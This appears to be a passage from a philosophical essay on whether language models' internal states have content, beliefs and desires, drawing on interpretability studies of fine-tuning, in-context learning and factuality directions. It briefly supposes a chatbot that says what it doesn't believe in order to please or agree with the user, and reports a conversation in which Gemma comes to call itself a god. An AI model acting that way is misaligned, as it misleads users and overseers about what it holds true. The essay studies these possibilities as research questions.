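| 5 | 1.07 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 1.17 | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| Many | about 1 | about 1 | about 1 |

If the road authority scores only the prediction of "slippery", the weight to "raincoat" never changes. By the end of training, a report of snow promotes "raincoat" as strongly as a report of rain does.

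When the state is active for snow, it might still mean *rain* and be mistaken, or it might now mean *rain or snow* and be correct. It might also have one content in connection with "raincoat" and another in connection with "slippery", or no determinate content at all. The theories disagree:

| Theory | Content after fine-tuning | Is the state mistaken about snow? |
|---|---|---|
| Dretske (1988) | *Rain* for "raincoat", and probably *rain or snow* for "slippery" | Only when it promotes "raincoat" |
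| Papineau | The condition in which each output succeeds | Only when it promotes "raincoat" |
| Usher | Rain and snow tie on present statistics | No |
| Fodor | *Rain or snow*, since neither response now depends on the other | No |
| Ryder | Equivocal, if rain and snow both explain how well the inputs match | No definite answer |
| Buckner | *Rain or snow*, from the start of fine-tuning | No, but its early silence about snow was a mistake |

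The view that the state still means *rain* in both roles is hard to defend. A penguin's wings descend from wings that selection favored for flying, but its inability to fly doesn't mean its wings are defective. Godfrey-Smith proposed in 1994 that a trait's function is whatever explains why selection has recently maintained it. Coelho Mollo and Millière likewise appeal to what makes a state persist through fine-tuning. The road authority's training maintains the state because it indicates both kinds of weather.

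But that training had nothing to do with the link to "raincoat". The link still exists only because the state used to indicate rain, so it can reasonably be said to misfire when it snows. This gives one state two contents, which Hofmann and Schulte would call counterintuitive. Engineers may find it less strange, because they know that fine-tuning for one task can damage performance on another, and here the damage comes from a state that serves both.

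Even the content behind "slippery" is unclear for a while. Reports of rain produced 84 percent of that weight's growth in the first ten rounds, because the state was hardly active for snow. The state then came to respond to snow because it already influenced the right output. After round 5, there may be no answer to whether it means *rain* or *rain or snow*. Someone who thinks that functions come in degrees should expect this. It is also the best reply to Fodor's first objection, because content that changes gradually doesn't require a particular lesson at which learning ends.

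In real networks, researchers can compare a feature's direction before and after fine-tuning. The cosine similarity of 0.74 between the two backtracking directions suggested that fine-tuning had largely kept that feature, but similar directions may not have the same content. In the road example, the state's incoming weights change from $(1, 0)$ to about $(1, 1)$. Their cosine similarity is 0.71, yet the state now responds to snow as strongly as to rain. The two similarities measure different things, so the road example doesn't show that the backtracking feature changed its meaning. To find out whether it did, researchers would also have to compare what activates the feature and how it affects the output before and after fine-tuning.

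### Adding eyes and hands to a trained model

Developers sometimes add a stage of training without changing the language model's weights. For Flamingo, which processes images and text, they froze a language model's weights and trained only the parts that connect it to an image network. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this connection adds nothing to what the language model's states refer to, though the whole system inherits any reference those states already had.

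Dretske's argument about growing lists of cues suggests that the connection could still tell us something about what the state means. Suppose a photograph of a downpour activates the frozen model's rain state. If the state means *text with many signs of rain*, it is now mistaken, because the photograph contains no text. If it means *rain*, it is correct, and the system has gained another way to detect rain. The second reading seems more natural, particularly if training connected photographs of rain to this state because its existing effects on the output were useful. But a critic can say that the new connection gave the state a new content.

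SayCan, a robot system, uses a language model to break a spoken instruction into simple actions, which a separate controller carries out. The language model is not trained on whether the actions succeed. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that connecting the model to a robot body does not change the content of the model's states. They contrast SayCan with RT-2, whose developers took a model trained on images and text and fine-tuned it to control a robot. Fine-tuning can give states new functions because it favors states that help the robot handle objects. A state from the original model could then have one role from text and another from the robot's movements, like the state in the road example.

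### How reading examples can resemble training

A network's performance can also change through in-context learning, while its weights stay fixed. For example, if a prompt contains a few English words with their French translations, a language model will often translate the next word without any instruction.

One explanation is that the network's forward pass, the single calculation that leads from an input to an output, can do the work of gradient descent. Suppose a prompt contains pairs of numbers $(x_i, y_i)$, and the task is to find a multiplier $m$ such that $y = mx$. Starting from $m = 0$, one step of gradient descent on the squared error gives

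$$m = \eta\sum_i y_i x_i, \qquad\text{so the prediction for a new } x \text{ is}\qquad mx = \eta\sum_i y_i\,(x_i x).$$

The last expression compares the new input with each earlier one and adds up the earlier outputs, each weighted by how well its input matches. A simplified form of attention, the part of a language model that brings in information from earlier tokens, can calculate exactly this sum. With the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), a step size of 0.2 and a new input of 3, the sum is $0.2\,(2\times3 + 4\times6) = 6$. Gradient descent gives the same answer by first setting $m$ to 2, but a network using attention doesn't have to store that number.

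Von Oswald and colleagues found that networks trained to predict sequences can develop calculations of this kind. Coelho Mollo and Millière use this result to argue that a context can give states new functions. They describe pretraining as an outer loop that teaches the network how to learn, and each forward pass as an inner loop in which it learns a particular task. If the examples in the context come from a task that concerns the world, the inner loop should favor activations that help with that task. They cite an experiment by Patel and Pavlick in which the prompt pairs the names of colors with the amounts of red, green and blue in each, and the model has to give the amounts for another color. Whether its answer is right depends on what that color looks like.

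Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a network that got its weights by accident would begin to acquire functions after even a brief period of fine-tuning. They could use this to answer the objection that a forward pass is too short to give anything a function, because it suggests that the length of the history matters little.

It is less clear that the inner loop *selects* anything. The sum above combines the earlier outputs in one calculation, without trying alternatives and keeping the successful ones. The text also sets the standard of success. If every example in the prompt had the amounts of red and blue swapped, the implied task would be to swap them again, and the inner loop would favor whatever did so. The context can therefore make a model's states track the world only as far as the examples do, and pretraining has the same limitation.

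### Sixteen words on a grid

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, whose title stands for "in-context learning of representations", showed that a context can change a model's activations a great deal. They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid. They then wrote out a long walk over the grid, in which each word was a neighbor of the one before, and gave it to Llama-3.1-8B. They measured how far apart the average activations $\mathbf{h}_i$ of neighboring words were with a quantity called the Dirichlet energy,

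$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert \mathbf{h}_i - \mathbf{h}_j \rVert^2,$$

where $A_{ij}$ is 1 for neighbors and 0 otherwise. As the walk got longer, the energy fell, and a two-dimensional picture of the activations came to look like the grid. Shortly after the energy reached its minimum, the model became much better at predicting permissible next words.

The days of the week already form a ring in their usual order in the model's activations. When Park and colleagues arranged the days in a different ring, the old ring remained in the two dimensions along which the activations varied most, and the new one appeared in the next two. The model still followed the new order when it predicted the next day.

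Park and colleagues suggest that the model reorganizes its representations and uses the reorganized representations to make predictions. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* offers a simpler explanation. Some of a model's attention heads copy information about the previous token. Others detect earlier occurrences of the current token and make the model more likely to predict whatever came next. If "bird" once followed "apple", the model can predict "bird" the next time it reaches "apple", without representing a grid.

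The paper tested this by switching off heads. The model normally gave permissible words a total probability of about 0.90. This fell to about 0.40 without the 32 heads best at finding earlier occurrences, and to about 0.30 without the 32 best at copying the previous token. Switching off 32 other heads, chosen at random, lowered it only to about 0.85. The grid-like picture disappeared without the copying heads but remained without the heads that find earlier occurrences, even though the model then predicted badly.

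Copying alone can produce such a grid. Suppose each word starts with an independent random list of numbers, and the average of its neighbors' lists is then added to its own. In the middle of the grid, the cosine similarity between neighboring words rises from about 0 to 0.4, while between diagonal words it rises only to 0.1. The grid emerges because neighboring words' lists have been mixed together. Copying doesn't explain everything, since the heads copy from the start of the text but the grid appears only after many tokens.

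If this explanation is right, the activations carry information about the grid, but indicating the grid isn't their function. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, 2026) tested whether models could use the information for another task. After the walk, they gave examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the one two steps below it, and asked the model to apply the rule to a new word. Four openly available models got at most about 40 percent right on the four-by-four grid. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates instead, some got more than 75 percent, so they could learn the rule. Lepori and colleagues call the representations from the walk largely "inert". Reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5, did better when the words were in a line but failed on grids.

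### Recruitment without new weights

Later in 2026, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues showed in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* that models can use the information after seeing solved examples. They put up to 32 of these before the same kind of problem. Each example had its own walk, with the words (names of fruit) in different places, so the model couldn't copy an answer. Nine models from seven families improved. Examples with a differently shaped graph also helped.

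A probe could identify which words were neighbors in the final grid equally well with and without the examples, so the examples did not improve the representation of the grid. They did change where the information was and how much the model's predictions depended on it. With more examples, the activations that carried the information moved in a direction nearly at right angles to the old ones, and a probe trained on activations produced with examples failed on those produced without them. When Matsutani and colleagues removed the information about the grid, the damage to predictions, relative to that from removing a random part of the activations, was greater if the prompt contained examples.

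This seems to closely resemble Dretske's recruitment. An indicator that had little influence on the output gains influence after the model processes examples in which what it indicates would have led to the right answer. Unlike in the rat's case, the examples contain the right answers, and the indicator's direction changes. If a state remains the same state only if its direction stays the same, then the examples replaced the old indicator with a new one that influences the output. Litch's question about what makes an indicator the same over time arises even within a single prompt.

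Matsutani and colleagues point out that the comparison with removing random parts doesn't show that information about the grid matters more than other information relevant to the task.

### When a conversation changes what counts as factual

Ordinary conversations can have effects similar to those of unusual inputs like the grids of fruit. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separates true answers from false ones. They used yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and recorded the activations while the model processed each possible answer.

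The first direction failed an easy test. When a user announced that it was "opposite day" and asked for false answers, the direction soon marked false answers as factual. It may have been tracking which answer was appropriate, which matched the truth only when the user wanted true answers. The researchers then fitted a new direction that also used questions from opposite day, so that it had to track the truth in both settings.

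Even the improved direction reversed during longer conversations. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In another, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. By the end, the direction marked the false answers to questions on the conversation's topic as the factual ones, but still mostly sorted general facts correctly. Gemma's accuracy, in percent, changed in a similar way:

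| Questions about | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| What kind of model it is | 90.0 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 36.4 | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8 | not tested | 0 |

If the direction means *true*, the model now misrepresents claims about chakras as true. If the direction has acquired a new content, the model may not be making a mistake. Or the direction may always have meant something like *what the character speaking here accepts as true*. In a conversation with no special role, that character is a well-informed assistant, so the direction follows the truth. It also follows the truth when the character plays opposite day, because someone playing that game still knows the truth while saying the reverse. A character who believes in chakras accepts different claims about chakras but the same ones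 about sound.

This last reading fits the other results best. When Lampinen and colleagues had two copies of a model argue about whether they were conscious, the direction flipped back and forth with the speaker. Replaying a conversation that Gemma hadn't written had about as much effect as having one with it, while a science-fiction story that the model had been asked to write had much less. Lampinen and colleagues prefer role-playing to a change of belief as the explanation. Pretraining also tends to favor tracking writers' beliefs over tracking the truth.

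It isn't certain that the network uses the direction. Lampinen and colleagues measured it after the answer was in the text, so it could not have caused that answer. They also intervened with a different direction, taken from just before the answer, which normally made "yes" more likely. After the conversation about chakras it made "yes" less likely, but after the one about consciousness it still had its usual effect. They studied only a few conversations, and the smallest Gemma model they tested showed little change.

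### New content or an old function

A honeybee dances to direct other bees to nectar. One dance may indicate a field 200 meters away that no bee has danced about before. Millikan uses such cases to show how an old function can produce new contents. Selection gave bees a general rule for matching dances to places, and that rule gives each dance its particular content.

Most changes within a context seem to alter what a component indicates without giving it a new function. Pretraining favored heads that copy the previous token and heads that find earlier occurrences of a token because all sorts of text contain repetition. When these heads process a walk over a grid of words, they indicate something new about "apple", but their function is still to indicate what came before a word. Similarly, if the factuality direction follows what the current character accepts, we can explain why it flips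 without assigning it a new function.

The solved examples used by Matsutani and colleagues are a better candidate for creating a new function, since they change which information controls the output. Pretraining presumably gave the model its general ability to use examples, but this doesn't rule out a new function. A rat's ability to learn from food also predates its training, and the training still gives the rat's state a function. The more important difference from the rat is that the model's new arrangement disappears with the prompt, so the indicator is inert again for the next user.

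## Beliefs and desires, or only links from indicators to outputs

Suppose training has given one of GPT-2's states the content that it is raining. The state might still not be a belief. The same belief can lead to different actions depending on what a person wants. Someone who believes that it is raining will take an umbrella if she wants to stay dry, put out a bucket if she wants rainwater, and bring in the washing if she wants dry clothes. How she acts on her desire to stay dry also depends on many other beliefs, such as where the umbrella is and when the bus comes. A belief and a desire can also lead her to do something she has never done before, such as holding a tray over her head because she can't find the umbrella.

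Conditioning can produce much simpler arrangements. Lockery and Stich describe the sea slug *Aplysia*, which pulls in its gill when something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout. If experimenters shock the slug's tail when one sensory neuron in the siphon is active, the gill later responds more strongly to that neuron, but not to neurons whose activity didn't coincide with shocks. On Dretske's account, the neuron would then represent a touch in one place, but the only use of that content would be to withdraw the gill.

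According to Lockery and Stich, Dretske saw only one major difference between the slug's belief and a person's: people have more beliefs, connected in richer networks. They reply that human beliefs are also far more specific than indication allows. Oedipus believed that Jocasta would be a good person to marry but didn't believe this of his mother, although any state that indicated one also indicated the other. And a man can believe that his wife's ring has a diamond in it without being able to tell diamonds from fakes. The thoughts *Jocasta* and *my mother* differ in what they would lead Oedipus to do, given everything else he believed and wanted. So the way a state combines with others may help determine its content, as well as whether it is a belief.

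### A test for combination

Let $b$ be $+1$ if a system takes it to be raining and $-1$ if it doesn't, and let $d$ be $+1$ if it wants to get wet and $-1$ if it wants to stay dry. Let $y$ measure how strongly it tends to go outside. If each state has its own fixed link to the output, then

$$y = \alpha b + \beta d + c,$$

and rain changes $y$ by $2\alpha$ whatever the system wants. But rain should send a child who wants to jump in puddles outside and keep a child who wants to stay dry indoors. That requires a term such as $\gamma\,b\,d$, in which the effect of each state depends on the other. A researcher could look for it by calculating

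$$[y(\text{rain, wet}) - y(\text{no rain, wet})] - [y(\text{rain, dry}) - y(\text{no rain, dry})],$$

where "wet" and "dry" stand for what the system wants. This is zero if there are only separate links, and $4\gamma$ if there is also a combined term.

Neural networks can easily learn such a term. Othello-GPT does something similar when it combines a disc's color with whose turn it is. But a system could also get the right results from four states, one for each pairing of weather and wish, each with a fixed link to going out or staying in. With 20 conditions and 20 goals, it would need 400 such links, whereas a system that combines beliefs with desires needs only 40 states and a general way to put them together.

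A better test therefore uses pairings that weren't in the training data. Suppose engineers train a system on 300 of the 400 pairings, and each pairing calls for one of ten actions. If the system has only stored a link for each pairing, it should get about 10 of the other 100 right by guessing. If it combines a belief with a desire, it should get most of them right. Engineers can test an internal state in the same way. If a state is a belief that it is raining, changing it should change the output in whatever way suits the current goal, even when training never paired that goal with rain.

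### Dretske on desire

Dretske based his account of desire on the fact that a rat that has just eaten won't learn much from being given food. Hunger is a desire *for food* because it makes food rewarding to the rat. As Ludwig reports it, Dretske's "pure desire" for $R$ is a tendency to link an indicator to a movement when making that movement while the indicator is active brings about $R$.

Belief and desire then play different roles in explaining the rat's behavior. $C$ came to control lever pressing because of what it indicated, and the rat learned to press the lever, rather than do something that produced no food, because it wanted food. After training, $C$ and hunger together cause the rat to press. This fits the comparison of beliefs to maps by which we steer, because a map affects where you go only if you want to go somewhere.

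This makes the effect of $C$ depend on desire, but only weakly. Hunger can switch the link from $C$ to the lever on and off. But if the rat is thirsty, and there is water behind a door whenever the light is on, $C$ will not send it to the door until reward has built a second link. A person who learned that the light means both food and water could immediately use this belief to get either. Ludwig's objection that a belief has open-ended effects therefore also applies to Dretske's desires.

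*Content, intention, and explanation* raises a related problem about sequences of behavior. Dretske's theory may explain single actions, but some series of actions make sense only because each action contributes to a goal, or because the agent expects to reach it. Other coherent series need no such expectation. A rat's lever press may cause a click, the click may send the rat to a tray, and the sight of food there may make it eat. Each action brings about the condition that triggers the next, so a chain of links is enough to explain the series. Buying sun cream in March for a holiday in July is different, because nothing in March creates a need for sun cream.

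Language models can easily produce chains because they respond to their own earlier output. A model that writes a numbered plan and then carries it out may therefore be responding to its own list one item at a time. To test whether the goal also guides it, a researcher could make step 3 impossible and see whether the model finds another way to reach the goal, even if that means changing steps 4 and 5.

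### Where a trained network would keep its reward system

A simple theory of desire, on which to want something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about, counts too many dispositions as desires. GPT-2 is disposed to write "coat" after "rain", but that hardly shows that it wants to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a case from Dennis Stampe in which a tennis player is disposed to double-fault but has no desire to. It also reports the view that judging something to be good can lead to action without any prior desire.

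The philosopher Timothy Schroeder proposed a reward theory of desire in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) and later developed it with Nomy Arpaly. As Haas explains in *Reinforcement learning*, the theory holds that you want something for its own sake if your brain's reward system treats representations of it as a reward, and are averse to it if the system treats them as a punishment. For example, if you want your team to win, seeing it win produces a reward signal. Stronger desires produce stronger signals, which have more influence on movement. Much of the evidence concerns dopamine neurons, whose firing closely follows temporal-difference learning, the family of learning rules that includes DQN's.

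Schroeder's theory covers only what people want for its own sake. Haas prefers a theory on which to want something is to assign it either reward or expected value. Grinding coffee beans may not be rewarding, but it has expected value because it leads to a cup of coffee. So Haas's theory covers wanting to grind the beans as well as wanting the coffee.

In preference training with a reward model, the reward system is easy to identify, but it is outside the chatbot. Haas points out that researchers design rewards to tell an artificial learner what they want it to achieve. An animal isn't given such rewards, so its brain must turn sensations such as the taste of an apple into rewards. On Schroeder's theory, then, the best candidate for something with desires during training is the chatbot, reward model and training program together. Developers normally run the chatbot without the reward model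 or training program, which seems to leave it with no desires.

Direct preference optimization doesn't use a separate reward model even during training. One can calculate a reward that the trained model implicitly gives an answer $y$,

$$r(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

apart from a constant that is the same for all answers to the same prompt. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training raised an answer's probability from 0.001 to 0.004, this is about 0.14. But the calculation also needs $\pi_0$, the model before training. The number describes how training changed the chatbot, and doesn't have to correspond to any state that the chatbot uses.

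DQN has a stronger case for having desires on Haas's theory than on Schroeder's, because its estimates of future reward remain in its weights after training. A frozen copy no longer gets any reward, but it still gives one move a higher expected value than another. Haas's theory seems to count this as desire, while Schroeder's would require something that the system still treats as rewarding in itself.

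In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada treats the reward function as the source of everything a reinforcement learner seeks for its own sake. If the function rewards cheese but not grapes, the learner may pick grapes by accident or out of ignorance, but it can't do so knowingly and competently. Learning can improve its predictions of reward but can't replace the reward function. Sripada allows that particular objects can become rewarding through experience. For example, a child might come to care about the Detroit Lions because watching them meant time with Dad and friends, and afterwards the team itself is a source of reward.

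Part of being a desire is making the same belief lead to one action rather than another. One could say that a frozen chatbot still seeks whatever its reward function rewarded, just as a copied state keeps its function on the historical account of content. But a record of past rewards doesn't show that any state in the chatbot now plays the role of a desire. Researchers who want to find desires in a trained network should therefore look for states that change which action it takes on the same information, whether or not a reward signal is still present.

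### Choosing by looking ahead

Reinforcement learners differ in how far they separate information from goals. Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that artificial reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency. Some also use a model of their environment to search forward through possible actions and outcomes, and Butlin thinks these can do something that may reasonably be called acting for reasons.

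For example, a maze might have food at the end of the left path and water at the end of the right. For a hungry animal, food is worth 1 and water 0.2, and for a thirsty one, the values are reversed. What psychologists call a habit-based learner stores only the value of each path. After learning while hungry, it gives the left path 1 and the right path 0.2. If it then becomes thirsty, it still goes left. With each trip, the value of the left path moves halfway towards 0.2, falling to 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and so on, but never below the value of the right path. Unless the learner sometimes explores at random, it will never switch to the path with water.

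A learner that searches forward stores where each path leads, separately from what each outcome is worth. It calculates

$$\text{value}(a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid a)\,U(s'),$$

where $P(s' \mid a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to outcome $s'$, and $U(s')$ is how much that outcome is worth. When the learner becomes thirsty, $U$ changes and the right path's value rises to 1 immediately. If it learns that the food and water have changed places, $P$ changes and it goes the other way. Here $P$ plays the part of belief and $U$ the part of desire, and either can change without the other.

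A habit-based learner could imitate this by storing one set of values for when it is hungry and another for when it is thirsty. It would then behave just like the other learner in both conditions. But if the food and water changed places while it was hungry, it would have to learn about the change again when it became thirsty, whereas a learner that searches forward would need to learn about it only once.

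A system that uses forward search can still have only one goal. A chess program can use its model of the game to consider thousands of positions, but it values them all by how likely they are to lead to a win, and its information never serves another goal. Engineers also write the search procedure of many such programs by hand. If a system's reasons have to come from its own learning, it matters whether the system learned how to combine its estimates or learned only the estimates.

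Calling a system an agent doesn't settle whether it has beliefs and desires. *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that researchers already used the word for trained policies in 1995, before deep learning, without claiming that the training produced anything like an agent's thinking. According to the post, the success of reinforcement learning in video games and robotics is only weak evidence that it does. Butlin thinks that reinforcement learning gives rise to goals and supervised learning doesn't, but even a system with goals may pursue them by habit.

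In another paper, from 2025, Butlin requires more for desire than for agency. According to Millière and Buckner's *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), Butlin holds that a system with desires must use its goals in practical reasoning and must have acquired a coherent set of goals through learning. Most systems built around language models don't meet the learning requirement, because designers give them their goals. The reasoning requirement is close to the combination test. The learning requirement is harder to justify, since a rat's hunger comes from evolution and still combines with what the rat has learned.

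### Goldstein and Levinstein on language models

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein conclude that language models have robust internal representations, but it is an open question whether they have beliefs and desires. They start from the interpretationist view, associated with Dennett and Donald Davidson, that what a system believes and wants depends on the best explanation of its behavior. They quote Robert Stalnaker's definition, which defines each in terms of the other. To want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if your beliefs were true, and to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy your desires if it were true.

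Goldstein and Levinstein reject the objection that a language model can't do much because it only produces text. They point out that some models control robots, such as Google's PaLM-E, which can direct a robot arm to pick out a bag of chips from other objects when someone asks for it. They also think that text alone offers enough choices, because a person who could act only by writing would still have beliefs and desires. This seems right, since the combination test requires outputs to depend on beliefs and goals together, not to involve physical movement.

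As evidence of planning, they cite experiments by Mei and colleagues (2024) with economic games. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and the other accepts or rejects the division. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. The older of two versions of ChatGPT offered more as proposer if it had already played the responder. GPT-4's offers didn't change, but it asked for less as responder if it had already played the proposer. The older model's beliefs may have changed, if it learned what a responder is likely to accept, or its desires may have changed, if it came to care more about fairness. There may also be only a link between texts, with the earlier text making larger numbers more likely. The result fits all three explanations equally well.

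Coding agents, which are language models that can use tools such as editors and file systems, provide stronger evidence. They divide a task into parts, write code in several files, run tests and try something else when a plan fails. It is natural to say that such an agent believes a file contains a bug and wants the tests to pass. The same belief leads the agent to edit the file if its task is to fix the program, and to write a warning if its task is to review the program.

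Goldstein and Levinstein mention several complications. Users set the agents' goals, and each session starts without memory of the last. Neither seems decisive, since an employee's goals may come from a manager, and someone with severe memory loss still has beliefs for an afternoon. A more serious complication is Millière's argument that preference training creates shallow tendencies that depend on the wording of a prompt. The agent's behavior may come from a mix of pretraining, fine-tuning and instructions, with no overall ranking of its goals.

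They regard this instability as perhaps the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. A small change in a prompt can produce very different behavior, which makes it hard to explain the outputs as different means to one goal. They suggest two replies. Each session might produce a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so that one instance wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. Or the model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things because it doesn't always say what it believes.

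The reply about separate agents makes the combination test more demanding, because a session may contain only a few choices from which to infer a goal. The reply about pleasing the user makes the behavioral evidence much weaker. If a chatbot says Cairo was dry, it may believe this and want to inform the user, or believe the opposite and want to agree with the user. With enough freedom to adjust both the belief and the desire, an interpreter can explain almost any answer. Someone would have to examine the model's internal states to choose between the explanations.

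Goldstein and Levinstein find the question of whether language models have beliefs easier to investigate on the representationalist view of Fodor and Dretske, which holds that a belief is an internal representation with the right role. Researchers can inspect and alter every activation in a language model, which they can't do with a brain. But a representation that guides behavior under one wording of a prompt but not another may still be too unstable to count as a belief.

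Goldstein and Levinstein also discuss Grace Helton's argument that a state is a belief only if the thinker can revise it in response to strong evidence. Frozen weights may seem to fail this condition. They reply that a model can revise its activations when new information appears in its input. On this view, a chatbot could have current beliefs in its activations even if its weights store information that it can't revise.

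Cappelen and Dever are much more confident that language models have beliefs and intentions. Their 2025 argument, as Millière and Buckner describe it, is that we can recognize that a language model answers questions just as we recognize that a person does, and that answering a question makes sense only for something with beliefs and intentions. This infers too much from the word "answers". A calculator answers questions about arithmetic in an ordinary sense of the word, and nobody infers that it has intentions. Whether a language model answers in the sense that requires beliefs and intentions depends on the same disputed facts about combination.

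### What the experiments show

Researchers sometimes look for beliefs by training a probe to separate true statements from false ones. Herrmann and Levinstein proposed in 2024 that the state a probe finds must meet four conditions to count as anything like a belief. It must be accurate and logically coherent, the same method of reading it must work across topics, and the model must use it. Levinstein and Herrmann also found that some probes did worse than chance on the negations of the statements they had been trained on. Ignoring the word "not" would explain such results, because a probe that sorts 80 percent of the original statements correctly would then sort only 20 percent of their negations correctly.

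Even the condition that the model use the state is weaker than the combination test, because a fixed link from the state to an output counts as use. A state that always makes the model write "true" could meet all four conditions without serving any other goal.

Work on reasoning provides better evidence that networks can combine states in a general way. Millière and Buckner describe a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues of a network trained on short symbolic programs. A program might set x to a number and y to x, so that the network has to follow the chain to find the value of y. Interventions on the network's activations showed that it used some of them as an addressable memory, and that attention heads moved information according to the program's structure, regardless of the particular variables and values. Early in training, the network had relied on shallow shortcuts. Belief and desire need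 a procedure of this kind, which works on new contents without a new link for each.

Still, following variables isn't practical reasoning, and language models trained on ordinary text may not keep such procedures separate from what they have learned. Millière and Buckner cite another 2025 study, by Kim and colleagues, which found a general mechanism for solving syllogisms in language models. What the models had learned about the world could override this mechanism when a valid conclusion was false. This shows that a general mechanism and a set of specific associations can compete within one network. It doesn't rule out beliefs, because people make similar mistakes.

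There is also some evidence that trained networks look ahead. Othello-GPT doesn't seem to play out sequences of moves before choosing one. But according to Millière and Buckner, Jenner and colleagues (2024) found that a chess network had learned to look several moves ahead, and Men and colleagues (2024) and Dong and colleagues (2025) found similar mechanisms in language models, which planned moves in text-based games or anticipated later tokens. These results weaken the view that such networks only react to the current situation. They don't show that the networks compare possible futures by how much each is worth, since it is possible to anticipate something without choosing it, as someone reciting a poem anticipates the next line.

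A model's written reasoning is weaker evidence of beliefs and desires than it looks, even when it states a goal, lists the relevant facts and derives an action from them. Millière and Buckner report that whether a reasoning trace is valid can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is correct, and that some models did better after training on invalid or even nonsensical traces. If changing a stated fact or goal in the trace doesn't change the answer, the model didn't reach the answer by combining the stated facts and goal.

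Stable preferences would be evidence of desires, but consistency is easy to overrate. Suppose a model chooses between every pair of options in a set. Its choices are consistent if it never prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. With three options, random choices are consistent 75 percent of the time. With five, 120 of the 1,024 possible patterns of choice are consistent, or about 12 percent. With eight, the figure is about 0.015 percent. Consistent choices across a large set are therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but they could still come from links between indicators and outputs rather than from desires. For example, a model that always chose the option with the more common name would be perfectly consistent.

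A better test would vary which action the model takes to lead to each outcome. If it prefers saving a forest to saving a museum, it should press the green button when that button saves the forest, and the red button when the prompt swaps them. It should still favor the forest when the prompt describes it in different words or asks for advice instead of a button press. Uncertain outcomes would make the test stricter, because the model should weigh how much it wants an outcome against how likely the outcome is. This weighing is difficult to measure in language models. Millière and Buckner report Keeling and Street's argument that a model's stated confidence, its consistency over repeated answers and its token probabilities are all unreliable guides to how confident it is in a claim.

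### Changing the goal and keeping the belief

Intervening on a model's internal states could show more directly than its choices do whether it combines information with goals. Suppose researchers have found a state that carries the information that it is raining. They give the model prompts in which someone wants to stay dry, fill a barrel or film a sunny street, and change only that state. If the model combines the information with the goal, its advice should change in a different way for each goal. The researchers then change only a state that carries the goal. The advice should change again, but the model's answer to "Is it raining?" should stay the same.

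The results would bear on the rain state as follows:

| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Forcing the state on makes "umbrella" more likely by the same amount under every goal | A fixed link from an indicator to an output |
| The effect suits the goal, but only for pairings that are common in the training text | Many stored links |
| The model ranks goals consistently, but its choice of means ignores what the prompt says about their effects | Links from the names of options to outputs |
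| Changing the goal state also changes what the model says about the weather | One state that mixes information with a goal |
| Each state can change alone, and the advice suits new pairings | States that combine as a belief and a desire do |

A state can have different effects in different contexts without passing this test. In Lampinen and colleagues' study of long conversations, a direction that normally made "yes" more likely had the opposite effect after a conversation about chakras. But nothing in the experiment connected this reversal to a goal.

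Even the last result in the table has two readings, because the goal may belong to a character in the text rather than to the model. To predict what a character who wants to stay dry will do, a model has to combine that character's beliefs and desires as the character would. It might do this for several characters in one story, just as a novelist can without sharing any of their desires. The experiment would then show that the model represents how beliefs and desires produce behavior, but not that it has beliefs or desires itself.

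Coding agents make the second reading less attractive. When an agent edits a file and runs the tests, it changes real files, unlike a character in a story, and the results become part of its next input. Suppose one goal state directed the agent's choices throughout a task, and changing that state redirected them while its information about the files stayed the same. It would then be hard to say what the agent lacked that a minimal desire requires.

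The two states needn't be perfectly separate. People who badly want a dry afternoon sometimes persuade themselves that the clouds are thin, but they still have beliefs about the weather. So a small effect of the goal on the model's report of rain would count against the model having beliefs only if the two states never varied independently.
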